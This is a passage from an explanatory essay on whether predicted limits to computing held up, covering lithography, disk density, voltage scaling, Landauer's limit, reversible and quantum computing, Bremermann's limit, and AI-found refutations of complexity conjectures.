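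Her broader conclusion, that forecasts of limits from a technology's own logic are likely to mislead, goes further than the evidence. She studied only one industry, in which the forecasts had conspicuously failed. The formula was also right throughout. A lens in air cannot have an aperture above 1, and no single exposure can print a regular pattern of lines with k₁ below 0.25. For the same 240-nanometre light, those two values give a limit of 60 nanometres. The experts' figure was 24 times larger because they used values that contemporary equipment could achieve.

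Later engineers gradually reached the actual lower limit. They replaced lamps with lasers at 248 and then 193 nanometres. They used phase-shifting masks, which reverse the light waves passing through one of two neighbouring openings so that the waves cancel in the gap and leave a sharp dark line. They also used the deliberately distorted masks that Markov describes. In immersion lithography, they filled the space between lens and wafer with water. Light bends less when it passes from the lens into water than into air, which allows a numerical aperture of 1.35.

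That gives lines 36 nanometres wide with equal gaps. The 69-nanometre figure in Markov's review corresponds roughly to a line plus its gap. To fit lines closer together, manufacturers print the pattern in several passes. In one method, they print widely spaced lines, coat the sides of each with a thin film, and remove the original lines. Each line leaves two strips of film behind, so the pattern is twice as dense, and they can repeat the process. Diffraction limits how closely lines can sit in one exposure, so manufacturers can still make denser patterns by adding exposures or coatings.

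Flagello wrote in *Forecasting Optical Lithography* that by 2016 factories were printing features one twentieth as wide as the wavelength of the light they used, and that "nobody predicted this". He worked for Nikon, which made lithography machines, and he doubted that extreme ultraviolet light was yet worth its cost. Its supporters had expected factories to adopt it for the "45-nanometre" generation of about 2007. Factories began using it in volume around 2019, some twelve years later than its supporters had expected, but Flagello's doubts did not hold up for long either.

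### Magnetic disks

A hard disk stores each bit in a patch of tiny magnetic grains. Heat can flip a grain's magnetisation if it supplies enough energy to overcome a barrier KV, where V is the grain's volume and K measures how strongly the material holds its direction of magnetisation. *The thermodynamic limits of magnetic recording* (Richter, Lyberatos and colleagues, 2012) gives the usual rule that the barrier must be about 40 kT for a grain to keep its magnetisation for roughly ten years, and at least 60 kT in a practical disk.

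The average time before a grain flips is about 10⁻⁹ seconds multiplied by exp(KV/kT). When KV is 40 kT, this is seven or eight years. Halving the grain's volume reduces it to half a second, and this sudden loss of stability is called the superparamagnetic limit.

Designers can compensate for smaller grains by using a material with a higher K, but writing to that material takes a stronger field, and the magnetic metals in the recording head limit the field it can produce. Bits made of fewer, larger grains would be stable and easy to write but too noisy to read. *Thermal stability of recorded information at high densities* (Charap, Lu and He, 1997) simulated these trade-offs for longitudinal recording, in which the bits lie flat along the disk's surface. It projected an upper bound of about 36 gigabits per square inch, given the heads available and the need for a readable signal.

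Semiconductor Digest reported that other estimates of the time went as high as 100 gigabits per square inch. It also described one way to reach higher densities, a coating of coupled magnetic layers that lost much less of its signal to heat than a conventional coating of similar magnetic thickness. Longitudinal disks on sale passed 50 gigabits per square inch and laboratory ones passed 100, according to the IEEE Magnetics Society's *Assault on Storage Density of 1 Terabit per Square Inch and Beyond*. Progress then stalled, and *Magnetic Recording Media* (2011), from the disk manufacturer Fuji Electric, puts the plateau just above 100. Charap and colleagues had identified a real obstacle but set the limit about three times too low.

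The industry got past the limit by magnetizing bits perpendicular to the disk surface instead of along it. In perpendicular recording, which reached the market in 2005, a magnetic layer beneath the recording surface strengthens the writing field, which lets designers use grains with a higher K. Density began to grow again, by about 40% a year. Weller and Doerner (1999) had already named perpendicular recording as a possible way forward, along with squarer bits, better signal processing and storing each bit in a single grain.

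The latest disks use heat to solve the writing problem. According to heise online's *Seagate Mozaic 4+*, a laser warms a spot to more than 400 °C, which makes the grains' magnetic direction easier to change just long enough for the head to write. The grains then cool and become stable. In March, Seagate (2026) announced volume shipments of drives that hold up to 44 terabytes, with more than 4 terabytes on each disk. Spread over both faces of a disk, that amounts to nearly 2 terabits per square inch, or about 50 times the 1997 bound.

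Richter and colleagues calculated a new bound for this kind of disk, based on a different problem. A hot grain may settle in the wrong direction while the head is writing. If m is the grain's magnetic moment and B the writing field, the chance of an error is at best

1/(1 + exp(2mB/kT)).

Smaller grains have a smaller magnetic moment m, and heating raises the temperature T, so both make errors more likely. The calculated limit is 20 terabits per square inch, assuming one grain per bit and allowing one wrong bit in 100. Present disks reach about a tenth of that density.

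Other problems may keep disks from reaching the bound. Seagate's roadmap extends to 10 terabytes per disk, about a quarter of the bound, and *Mass Capacity Storage in an AI Era* (Trantham, 2026) lists obstacles even to that. The head must fly closer to the disk, the sensor that reads the bits must shrink, and very small grains start to lose their magnetic strength.

### Voltage and clock speed

Two trends in computing did stop, both in the early 2000s. Until then, each generation of chips ran at a lower voltage and a higher clock speed than the last. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM had explained why this worked. A switching transistor uses power proportional to CV²f, where C is its capacitance, V the supply voltage and f the clock frequency. If every dimension shrinks to 70% and the voltage falls in proportion, the clock can run about 1.4 times as fast while each transistor uses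 half the power. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so the chip gets no hotter.

This requires the threshold voltage, at which a transistor turns on, to fall along with the supply voltage. But a transistor below its threshold still leaks, because a few electrons always have enough thermal energy to cross the barrier in the channel. At room temperature, lowering the threshold by 60 millivolts raises the leakage tenfold in an ideal transistor, and by less in a real one. In the transistors that Thompson and colleagues tested, leakage rose tenfold when the threshold was lowered by somewhat under 85 millivolts. At that rate, halving a threshold of 0.25 volts would multiply the leakage by 30 or more.

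Their 1998 list of limits included a minimum threshold of 0.25 volts for this reason. That limit has held up much better than the list's limits on oxide thickness and gate length. Supply voltages fell to a little over 1 volt by the mid-2000s and have since fallen only slowly, to about 0.7 volts.

With the voltage fixed, shrinking a transistor to 70% of its length and width and raising the clock speed in proportion leaves its power use the same. Twice as many transistors then fit in the same area, so each square centimetre produces twice the heat. Intel cancelled a planned 4-gigahertz Pentium 4 in 2004. The industry had predicted in its roadmap that clock speeds would reach 10 gigahertz within about a decade, but most processors stayed at 3 to 4. Some desktop chips now exceed 6 gigahertz in short bursts.

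The voltage limit depended less on the transistor's design than the other limits did. The 60-millivolt figure is kT/q multiplied by the natural logarithm of 10, where q is the electron's charge, so it doesn't depend on the properties of silicon or the transistor's dimensions. New insulators and fins can bring a transistor closer to 60 millivolts, but not below it. Researchers have built transistors that get below it by making electrons tunnel through the barrier instead of climbing over it, but these carry too little current to replace ordinary transistors.

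The limit on clock speed is less fundamental. Enthusiasts have run ordinary processors above 9 gigahertz by cooling them with liquid helium or nitrogen, so 10 gigahertz is probably possible for anyone willing to pay for the cooling. Hardly anyone is, because adding processors was a cheaper way to get more computing. Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip, and graphics chips have thousands of simple units working in parallel. Parallel processors do little to speed up calculations whose steps must run in sequence, so the end of clock scaling was a real loss for that kind of work.

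Insiders were also sometimes too optimistic about these limits. They knew about leakage and heat, but their roadmap still extended the old trend in clock speed for years.

### Chips in 2026

Moore's law has continued past many announcements of its end, including those based on the 1.4-micron and 0.10-micron limits. But it has slowed, and the names that manufacturers give their chips make it hard to tell how much.

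The name of a chip generation, such as "0.5 micron", once gave roughly the length of a gate, but it now only marks a place in a sequence of products. The name and the length already differed by 1998, when Thompson and colleagues expected gates of 0.10 microns in the "0.13-micron" generation. Since then the lengths in the names have shrunk much faster than the transistors. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, began volume production of "2-nanometre" chips in late 2025. Neighbouring gates on chips of that class are some 45 to 50 nanometres apart, and each gate is still more than 10 nanometres long.

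TSMC estimates that the generation after its "3-nanometre" chips has about 15% higher density for a typical mix of circuits, where the old pace would have doubled it. Memory cells have hardly shrunk in some recent generations. The last edition of the industry roadmap, published in 2016, forecast that from 2021 it would no longer be economical to make transistors smaller in the plane of the chip. Gate lengths have indeed barely changed, although improved layouts still fit more transistors into each square millimetre.

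Lithography can still print finer lines. The newest extreme-ultraviolet machines raise the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55, which in practice shrinks the smallest line they can print in a single exposure from about 13 nanometres to 8. Manufacturers can combine this with multiple patterning, as they did with 193-nanometre light. Leakage through a channel only a few nanometres long and the rising resistance of very thin wires are therefore now bigger obstacles to a smaller transistor than printing is, so chipmakers are starting to build upward. They already stack memory cells in hundreds of layers and join several chips in one package, and their researchers are building transistors on top of one another.

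## How firm are the ultimate limits on computation?

Physicists have also used thermodynamics and quantum mechanics to look for limits on every possible computer. John von Neumann made the first attempt around 1949, when he wrongly suggested that each logical operation must release roughly kT of heat. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM argued instead that only operations that lose information have to release heat, and this narrower claim has survived.

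### Erasing a bit

The Landauer limit follows from the second law of thermodynamics. A memory cell that is equally likely to hold 0 or 1 has an entropy of k ln 2. Resetting it to 0, whatever it held before, leaves one possible state and an entropy of zero. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. Surroundings at temperature T gain Q/T when they absorb heat Q, so Q must be at least kT ln 2. At 300 K this is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The aestivation argument, that advanced civilisations would wait for a colder universe before they compute, depends on the fact that this limit falls with temperature.

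The derivation assumes that the reset always works and that the two states are physically alike. A reset that succeeds only 80% of the time removes less information, so its minimum is 0.19 kT instead of 0.69 kT. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) describes an experiment in which erasing an asymmetric cell, with more room in one state than the other, took less than kT ln 2 of work. The second law still holds there, because a machine has to make up the difference with extra work when it squeezes the cell back into its smaller state.

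Nobody tested the limit directly for half a century, because the heat involved is so small. Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics*, used a single glass bead, two microns wide, in water. They switched a laser between two points 10,000 times a second, which created two wells for the bead with a barrier between them. The bead represented 0 in the left well and 1 in the right. To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier from more than 8 kT to 2.2 kT, pushed the bead towards the right by moving the water around it, and raised the barrier again. They calculated the heat from the bead's path, which a camera recorded.

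Quick erasures released much more heat than the limit. As the team stretched the cycle to about 40 seconds, the average fell to kT ln 2 and levelled off. Some individual cycles released less, and a few absorbed heat, because random collisions with water molecules pushed the bead the right way. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto gave a fuller account of the experiment in *Information and thermodynamics* (2015). They fitted the results to a constant plus a term that shrinks as the erasure takes longer. The constant was 0.72 kT, compared with a predicted 0.693 kT, and each measurement had an uncertainty of about 0.15 kT. They counted only the heat from the push, and simulations suggested that the heat they left out was about a tenth of the limit. *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014) confirmed the result by a method that did not require measuring such tiny amounts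 of heat.

The conclusion that every device obeys Landauer's limit comes from the second law of thermodynamics, since experiments with a bead can't show that every other device obeys it. Some philosophers of physics, including John Norton, have objected to using Landauer's principle to defend the second law, because the proof of the principle assumes that law. This circularity doesn't matter to an engineer who already accepts the second law. The experiments also show that a memory can come close to the limit if it works slowly enough, although chips use far more energy than the limit requires.

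### Computing without erasing

After the bead experiment, Eric Lutz, a member of the team, told Ball (2012) that "you cannot go below Landauer's limit" and that engineers would soon have to face it. But the limit applies to erasing information, and in 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, had shown that a computer can work without doing so.

An ordinary AND gate loses information, because an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. The Toffoli gate avoids this by having three inputs and three outputs. It passes the first two bits through unchanged and flips the third only if both are 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the first two, and running the gate again restores the original inputs. Toffoli gates are enough to build any logical function.

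Reversible computers leave many intermediate results behind, and erasing those would generate the heat that these computers are meant to avoid. Bennett's solution was to run the program forwards while keeping every intermediate result, copy the answer into blank memory, and then run the program backwards. The backward run clears the intermediate results by undoing the steps that made them. The machine ends with only the input and the answer, but it takes about twice as many steps and needs extra memory while it runs. Bennett later found ways to reduce the memory in exchange for more steps.

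Bennett's method avoids the Landauer limit, and experiments support the reasoning behind it. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) cites a test in which moving charge through a resistor, without erasing any known information, released much less energy than kT ln 2. Markov mentions superconducting circuits that also operated below the limit at 4 K, but notes that they did not seem to scale up.

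A real machine cannot completely avoid erasure, because it makes errors. Correcting an error means removing the unwanted information from the machine, which releases at least kT ln 2 of heat per bit. In *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, Reilly and Lloyd (2025) calculate that with an error rate of ε per step, the minimum heat from error correction grows in proportion to ε log(1/ε) times the number of steps. Better components reduce the heat per step, but a long computation on imperfect hardware always releases some.

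### Reversible chips

Engineers were interested in reversible logic for a more practical reason than the Landauer limit. When an ordinary chip switches a wire with capacitance C to a voltage V, it turns about ½CV² into heat. If the voltage instead rises gradually through a resistance R, over a time t much longer than RC, the loss is only about CV² × RC/t, so taking ten times as long reduces the loss to a tenth. This technique is called adiabatic switching. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents software for designing such circuits, describes the trade between speed and energy as roughly one for one.

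To recover the energy used in switching, a circuit must return the charge on the wire to the power supply, which it can do only if it still has the information that put the charge there. Discarding that information wastes the whole switching energy, which in today's chips is far greater than kT ln 2. Reversible logic could therefore save energy long before chips get near the Landauer limit, but it requires extra wires and gates, as well as steps to undo each calculation.

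A US government advisory group recommended reversible logic in 1984. DeBenedictis (2026), in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, counts about a dozen research programmes that have since made test chips. Many of the chips worked as expected, but none led to a commercial product. He attributes this mainly to the power supply, which has to take energy back from the chip and return it on every cycle. The supply holds this energy in an inductor, a component that stores energy in a current, and ordinary inductors lose too much of it. Engineers had identified this problem by 1993.

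As a remedy, he proposes a superconducting inductor, which works only at low temperatures. He calculates that one layer of existing material could power a reversible version of Horse Ridge, a chip that controls quantum computers at 4 K. A high-end AI processor would need hundreds of layers. Nobody has yet built either, so he is arguing only that the one component he thinks has held the field back is feasible.

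The best-known recent chip is Ice River, from the London company Vaire. In May 2025, Vaire told Fortune's Kahn (2025) that early tests suggested savings of half the electricity in many computations. In an August test, Ice River used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Michael Frank of Vaire said it was the first chip to combine reversible logic with an energy-recycling power supply on the chip. DeBenedictis called it much closer to a useful product than anything before it, while other engineers pointed out that the method is slow and that adding more chips to compensate costs money.

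A saving of 30% is small compared with the gap between current chips and the theoretical limit. Reilly and Lloyd estimate that one operation in a 5-nanometre transistor uses about 10⁻¹⁶ joules, about 35,000 times the Landauer limit. In 2012, Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues gave a factor of 1,000 and said chips were predicted to close the gap within a couple of decades. The two figures probably measure different things, but the prediction looks too optimistic by either measure. How much of the gap ordinary chips can still close is a question for forecasts of AI hardware. Reversible computing has not yet narrowed it, more than 50 years after Bennett showed that such computing was possible.

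### How fast can a system change?

A reversible computer can recover nearly all the energy it uses and still need a lot of it to run quickly. This led physicists to look for a speed limit that depends on the energy a computer contains, regardless of how much becomes heat.

In quantum mechanics, two states are orthogonal if a single measurement can always tell them apart. Leonid Mandelstam and Igor Tamm had already shown that a system needs a time of at least h/(4ΔE) to move from one state to an orthogonal one, where h is Planck's constant and ΔE is the spread in the system's energy. Because the spread can be enormous even when the average is modest, this did not limit the speed of a system with a given average energy. In 1998, Margolus and Levitin proved in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* that the time is also at least h/(4E), where E is the average energy above the system's lowest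 possible level.

The proof is short. A quantum state is a combination of energy levels Eₙ, each with a probability pₙ, and its overlap with its starting state after a time t is

S(t) = Σ pₙ exp(−2πiEₙt/h).

The system reaches a fully distinguishable state when S is zero. For any x ≥ 0, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Applying this to each term of S gives Re S ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) Im S. When S is zero, its real and imaginary parts are both zero, so 4Et/h must be at least 1, and t must be at least h/(4E).

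The theorem is as secure as quantum mechanics, and its bound is tight. Deffner and Campbell (2017), in *Quantum speed limits*, review a proof that an equal combination of two energy levels reaches both this bound and the older one. Such a system only swings back and forth between two states. Margolus and Levitin found that a system moving through a long series of distinguishable states takes about h/2E to pass through each, which allows about 3 × 10³³ states per second for each joule.

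### Lloyd's laptop

Hans Bremermann had used rougher estimates of this kind in the 1960s to argue about which problems machines could solve. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Lloyd applied the new theorem to an "ultimate laptop", a one-kilogram computer with a volume of one litre. He assumed that each logical operation moves the computer to a distinguishable state, so a computer with energy E can perform at most 4E/h operations per second. If all the laptop's mass is available as energy, E = mc² is 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, and the maximum is 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Dividing the energy among many processors does not change the total, because each one slows down in proportion.

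Lloyd estimated the memory limit from entropy, which measures how many states a system could be in. He modelled the laptop's contents as radiation with the same total energy, at a temperature of nearly 600 million kelvin. The radiation's entropy corresponds to 2 × 10³¹ bits. This estimate depends only weakly on which kinds of particle exist. Multiplying the number of kinds by 10,000 would raise the memory tenfold.

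| One-kilogram computer | Operations per second | Memory (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation filling one litre | 5 × 10⁵⁰ | 2 × 10³¹ |
| Ordinary matter, one bit per nucleus | about 10⁴⁰ | about 10²⁵ |
| Black hole | 5 × 10⁵⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁶ |

The Bekenstein bound is a more general limit on memory. A system of energy E that fits inside a sphere of radius R can hold at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. Jacob Bekenstein argued for it in 1981 by imagining the system being dropped into a black hole. If the system held more information than the bound allows, the total entropy of the black hole and its surroundings would seem to fall. Other physicists disputed his argument, but Horacio Casini later proved a version of the bound within quantum field theory. Nobody has tested the bound experimentally.

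For a one-litre sphere containing one kilogram, the bound is about 10⁴² bits, far above Lloyd's 2 × 10³¹, so it does not restrict the laptop at its normal size. The laptop reaches the bound only when compressed into a black hole about 10⁻²⁷ metres in radius, where the bound equals the figure in the last row of the table.

Lloyd acknowledged that these machines are far from anything buildable. The one-litre laptop would resemble, in his words, "a little piece of the Big Bang". Getting rid of its errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about the output of the Sun, and even then it could tolerate no more than one error in 10¹⁰ operations. He also did not know whether a black hole could compute at all. The speed limit, though, depended on the assumption that each operation needs its own distinguishable state, not on whether anyone could build the laptop.

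### Jordan's counterexample

That assumption is false. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, described a quantum computer that performs any number of operations while passing through only about three fully distinguishable states. (His abstract gives the theorem's minimum time as h/2E, twice the value that Margolus and Levitin proved for a single change, but the argument works with either.)

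The design starts from an idea of Richard Feynman's. Suppose a program consists of G quantum gates, which are the basic operations of a quantum computer. The computer has a row of clock qubits beside the qubits that hold the data, and exactly one clock qubit is set to 1. The position of the 1 records how many gates the computer has applied. Fixed forces between the qubits let the 1 move one place at a time. A move to the right applies the next gate to the data, and a move to the left undoes the most recent gate. The 1 therefore behaves like a particle moving along a track.

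Jordan instead began with the 1 spread out along the track in a broad wave, about G places wide. With no other change, parts of the wave would already have passed some of the gates at the start, so he added a stretch of about G dummy gates, which do nothing, before the program and another stretch after it. The wave starts entirely within the first stretch, where the program has not begun, and moves to the last, where the program has finished.

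A broad wave changes slowly. After moving one place, it still overlaps almost completely with its previous position, so the computer's new state is hard to distinguish from the old one even though the computer has applied another gate. The wave must move its whole width to become fully distinguishable from its starting state, and it does so about twice, however long the program is.

Broad waves also have little energy. In Jordan's design, the average energy is proportional to 1/G² and the running time to G², where G is the number of gates in the program. Making the program 1,000 times as long therefore divides the energy by a million and multiplies the running time by a million. Energy multiplied by time stays the same, so Margolus and Levitin's theorem allows the same number of distinguishable states, even though the computer performs 1,000 times as many gates.

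The gates stay in order even though the time of each one is very uncertain. The uncertainties are correlated, because the 1 can reach the tenth place only through the ninth. The wave also spreads as it travels, so Jordan added more dummy gates. In a worked example with 2G dummy gates on each side, the computer finishes the whole program with a probability of at least 88%. Each force involves at most four qubits, and Jordan showed how to arrange the qubits on a flat surface so that only nearby ones interact.

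Jordan's computer performs fewer gates per second as the program gets longer, even though the number of gates per second for each unit of energy grows without limit. Stronger forces would speed it up, but he left open whether any design could be arbitrarily fast with both its energy and its forces limited. He also did not know whether such a delicate machine could work with noise.

Other assumptions could restore a speed limit. If qubits must be some minimum distance apart and no signal travels faster than light, a gate on two neighbouring qubits takes at least as long as light takes to travel between them. For qubits a tenth of a nanometre apart, about the size of an atom, that is 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. Jordan thought such limits probably apply to our universe, and suggested that the firmest might come from Bekenstein's limits on information density. But he warned that the idea of distance may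 become unclear at the scale where both gravity and quantum mechanics matter.

So the theorem holds, but 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second is not a proven maximum for a kilogram of matter. That figure applies to computers in which every operation produces a state distinguishable from the one before, as when a gate flips a bit from 0 to 1 and the machine finishes the flip before starting the next operation. Reilly and Lloyd still used 4Et/h in 2025 as the limit on the number of operations in a time t. Charles Bennett and Rolf Landauer were more cautious in 1985, before the theorem or the laptop calculation was published, when they conjectured that energy need not limit computing speed in this way.

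### The noise objection

Jordan's unanswered question about noise was once an objection to quantum computers of every kind. A quantum computer works with superpositions, which are combinations of states, and almost any contact with the surroundings disturbs them. If each gate fails with probability p, the chance that N gates all succeed is (1 − p)ᴺ. At one failure per 1,000 gates, a program of a million gates would practically never finish correctly.

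In the 1990s, several leading physicists doubted that anyone could overcome the errors in quantum computers. Landauer proposed that papers on quantum computing carry a warning that the scheme "probably will not work". In 1995, William Unruh calculated how severely contact with the environment would limit the length of a computation. The following year, Serge Haroche and Jean-Michel Raimond described a large quantum computer as the experimenter's nightmare. Their doubts were reasonable. Ordinary computers correct errors by keeping spare copies of their data, but quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state, and checking a qubit by measuring it destroys its superposition. Quantum errors also include slight rotations that accumulate, not just complete flips.

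In 1995, Peter Shor found a way around these problems. His code spreads the state of one qubit over nine, without copying it, and measures only how the nine compare with one another. Those comparisons show where an error has occurred without revealing the data. The measurement also turns a slight rotation into either no error or a complete error, which the computer can reverse.

In 1996 and 1997 several groups, including Dorit Aharonov and Michael Ben-Or, proved that error correction can remove more errors than it introduces, even though it uses faulty gates. Suppose a code can repair any single fault, so it fails only when two occur together. If each part fails with probability p, the encoded operation fails with probability about Ap², where A is the number of pairs of faults that cause damage. Encoding therefore helps whenever p is below 1/A, which is the threshold. The encoded qubits can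 be encoded again, and each level squares the ratio of the failure probability to the threshold. If p is a tenth of the threshold, one level reduces the failure probability to a hundredth of the threshold, two levels to a ten-thousandth, and three to a hundred-millionth. The number of extra qubits grows far more slowly than the length of the computation.

The threshold theorem showed that noise does not rule out quantum computing in principle, provided the error rate is below a threshold and stays there as the machine grows. Errors in different places must also be mostly independent, and the computer needs a steady supply of fresh qubits to carry the errors away. Early estimates put the threshold as low as one error in a million operations, but later codes raised it to nearly one in 100.

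Google published the clearest experimental test in December 2024. Its researchers stored one encoded qubit in grids of 3 × 3, 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 data qubits, with extra qubits to check for errors. Each increase in size roughly halved the error rate, as the theory predicts for hardware below the threshold. The largest grid had an error rate of 0.14% per round of correction, and the encoded qubit lasted more than twice as long as the best single qubit on the chip. By the end of 2025, groups working with trapped ions and neutral atoms had also reported encoded qubits that outperformed their components.

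Useful machines need far lower error rates. At the rate of improvement Google measured, reaching one error in a million rounds would take about 1,500 physical qubits for each encoded one, and the Google chip had 105 in total. Craig Gidney, also at Google, estimated in 2025 that breaking a standard 2,048-bit encryption key would take just under a million noisy qubits, down from an estimate of 20 million in 2019.

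A few sceptics remain. The physicist Mikhail Dyakonov has argued that nobody could control a machine whose state takes more numbers to describe than there are particles in the observable universe. But engineers only need to keep the errors in each gate small, not set those numbers one by one. The mathematician Gil Kalai is more specific. He expects noise to keep quantum devices from ever reaching the quality that error correction requires, partly because errors in interacting qubits will be correlated. The 2024 result is evidence against him, although he has urged caution about Google's claims. In longer runs with a simpler code, Google's team did find bursts of correlated errors that set a floor on the error rate. These bursts occurred about once an hour, or once in three billion rounds, which is too rare to stop error correction from working but too frequent for the longest computations.

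## Does a limit on computing power limit what machines can solve?

In 1962 Hans Bremermann, a mathematician at Berkeley, used quantum mechanics to estimate how much data the fastest possible computer could process, and asked which problems would still be too big for it. In a time t, no measurement can distinguish energies closer together than about h/t, where h is Planck's constant. A computer of mass m has total energy mc², so it has at most about mc²t/h distinguishable energy levels. Bremermann allowed one bit for each level and put the maximum at 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second per gram.

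A computer with the mass of the Earth, 6 × 10²⁷ grams, could then process about 10⁷⁵ bits a second. Over 10¹⁰ years, his round figure for the Earth's age, it would process fewer than 10⁹³ bits. If checking one possibility takes at least one bit, no such machine could check more than 10⁹³ possibilities in that time. A problem with 309 yes-or-no choices has that many combinations.

Bremermann's rate is not a proven maximum, for the same reason that Lloyd's is not, but the conclusion about exhaustive search hardly depends on its exact value. If the true maximum were a billion times higher, the largest searchable problem would have about 339 choices instead of 309.

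### Games and pictures

Bremermann and the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby applied the limit to the problems that early AI researchers were working on. Claude Shannon had estimated that there are about 10¹²⁰ possible games of chess, so no machine could find the best move by playing out every game. Ashby considered a 20 × 20 grid of lamps, each on or off, which has about 3 × 10¹²⁰ possible patterns, far too many for a machine to classify one at a time.

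| What a search would list | Number | Below 10⁹³? |
|---|---|---|
| Positions in draughts (checkers) | 5 × 10²⁰ | Yes |
| Positions in chess | about 5 × 10⁴⁴ | Yes |
| 256-bit encryption keys | 10⁷⁷ | Yes |
| Games of chess | about 10¹²⁰ | No |
| Patterns on 20 × 20 lamps | 3 × 10¹²⁰ | No |
| 512-bit encryption keys | 10¹⁵⁴ | No |
| Positions in Go | 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ | No |

Bremermann thought that, for problems this large, the computers of 1962 could be considered about as fast as any future computer, and that progress would have to come from better methods. Ashby concluded that anyone studying complex systems must become an expert in simplifying them. It would have been a mistake to go further and infer that machines could never play these games well or recognise pictures.

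A computer can beat the best human players at Go without examining every legal position. An Earth-sized computer that processed a single bit for each position would need about 10⁷⁷ times the age of the Earth to finish. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told The New York Times that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at the game. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 19 years later.

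Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used a neural network that produced a list of promising moves and an estimate of who would win. The program followed the promising moves a short way ahead and relied on the estimate instead of playing every line to the end. It learned by playing 4.9 million games against itself, with 1,600 simulated lines for each move. At about 200 moves a game, that is between one and two trillion lines, roughly one for every 10¹⁵⁸ legal positions. This was enough because similar positions tend to have similar values, so the network could evaluate positions it had not been trained on.

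AlphaGo Zero did not play perfectly. In 2022 researchers trained a program to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, another Go program stronger than any human, and it won more than 90% of its games against KataGo. An exhaustive search would have left no such weaknesses. Bremermann's limit rules out that search, which is one way to play perfect Go, but people wanted a program that could beat a champion, and that did not require perfect play.

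Even perfect play does not always require an exhaustive search. To show that a move loses, a program needs to find only one winning reply. Jonathan Schaeffer's group proved in 2007 that perfect play in draughts leads to a draw, after examining about 10¹⁴ of the 5 × 10²⁰ positions. In chess, different games pass through the same positions, so a machine that stored each result would have to evaluate about 5 × 10⁴⁴ positions rather than 10¹²⁰ games. No computer now imaginable could do that, but it is within Bremermann's limit.

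Recognizing pictures turned out to be easier still. A standard test of handwriting recognition uses images of digits, each 28 × 28 pixels. Even if every pixel could only be black or white, there would be about 10²³⁶ possible images. By 1998, a neural network trained on 60,000 examples misread fewer than 1% of the digits in the test.

We can infer a limit on what machines can solve from a limit on computing power only if we know that no much faster method exists for solving the problem, which is a mathematical question. Breaking encryption may be a problem with no such shortcut. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at Bremermann's limit, could try every 256-bit key in about two minutes but would never get through the 512-bit keys. However, nobody has proved that breaking a practical cipher requires trying the keys.

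### A conjecture that failed

For many important problems, computer scientists have had to assume the answer. One standard assumption concerned 3-SAT, a problem about lists of conditions such as "A is true, or B is true, or C is false". Each condition mentions at most three variables, and the task is to find out whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every condition is met.

Trying every choice for n variables takes 2ⁿ steps, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)* gives the fastest proven method as of August 2026, which takes about 1.307ⁿ steps, or about 4 × 10¹¹ for 100 variables. With that method, a limit of 10⁹³ steps allows about 800 variables, compared with 309 when trying every choice.

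In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that every method for solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables and c is a fixed constant above zero. If it is true, researchers might find methods with smaller exponents, but they could never eliminate exponential growth. A stronger version covers k-SAT, in which each condition may mention up to k variables. It implies that as k grows, no method can do much better than trying every possible assignment.

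In October 2026, OpenAI's AI found an algorithm that breaks both hypotheses. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by Lance Fortnow on the blog he writes with Bill Gasarch, gives its running time as roughly

2^(O(n log log n/√log n)).

The exponent still rises with n, but more slowly than any fixed multiple of n. OpenAI also published a proof of a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an independent refutation, also checked in Lean. An internal Claude model found the paper's core algorithm on October 16 with no human input. The algorithm counts all the solutions as well as determining whether any exist.

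Many other claims about hard problems lost their support. One concerned edit distance, the number of single-letter changes needed to turn one text into another. The stronger hypothesis implied that the time needed to compute it must grow almost as fast as the square of the text's length. That may still be true, but researchers now need another reason to believe it. The algorithm also doesn't speed up some well-known problems related to 3-SAT, such as the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest tour through a list of cities. That problem can be translated into 3-SAT, but the translation adds so many variables that the speedup is lost.

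Anthropic's AI refuted two more conjectured limits in the same month. It found a method for checking whether any three of n numbers add up to zero in about n^1.9992 steps, although experts had believed no exponent below 2 was possible. It also found a method for computing the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network in n^2.9995 steps instead of n³. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes the reasons Gasarch had written down two years earlier for believing all three conjectures. His main reasons were that many people had looked for faster methods without success and that he thought the conjectures were true.

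Fortnow had been more guarded in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016). He conceded that nobody could be completely confident in such strong assumptions, though he thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon. The stronger exponential-time hypothesis lasted another ten years. The Unique Games Conjecture, a fourth assumption he and Gasarch relied on, turned out to be true. It implies that for many optimisation problems, finding even a good approximate answer is as hard as the hardest problems in NP.

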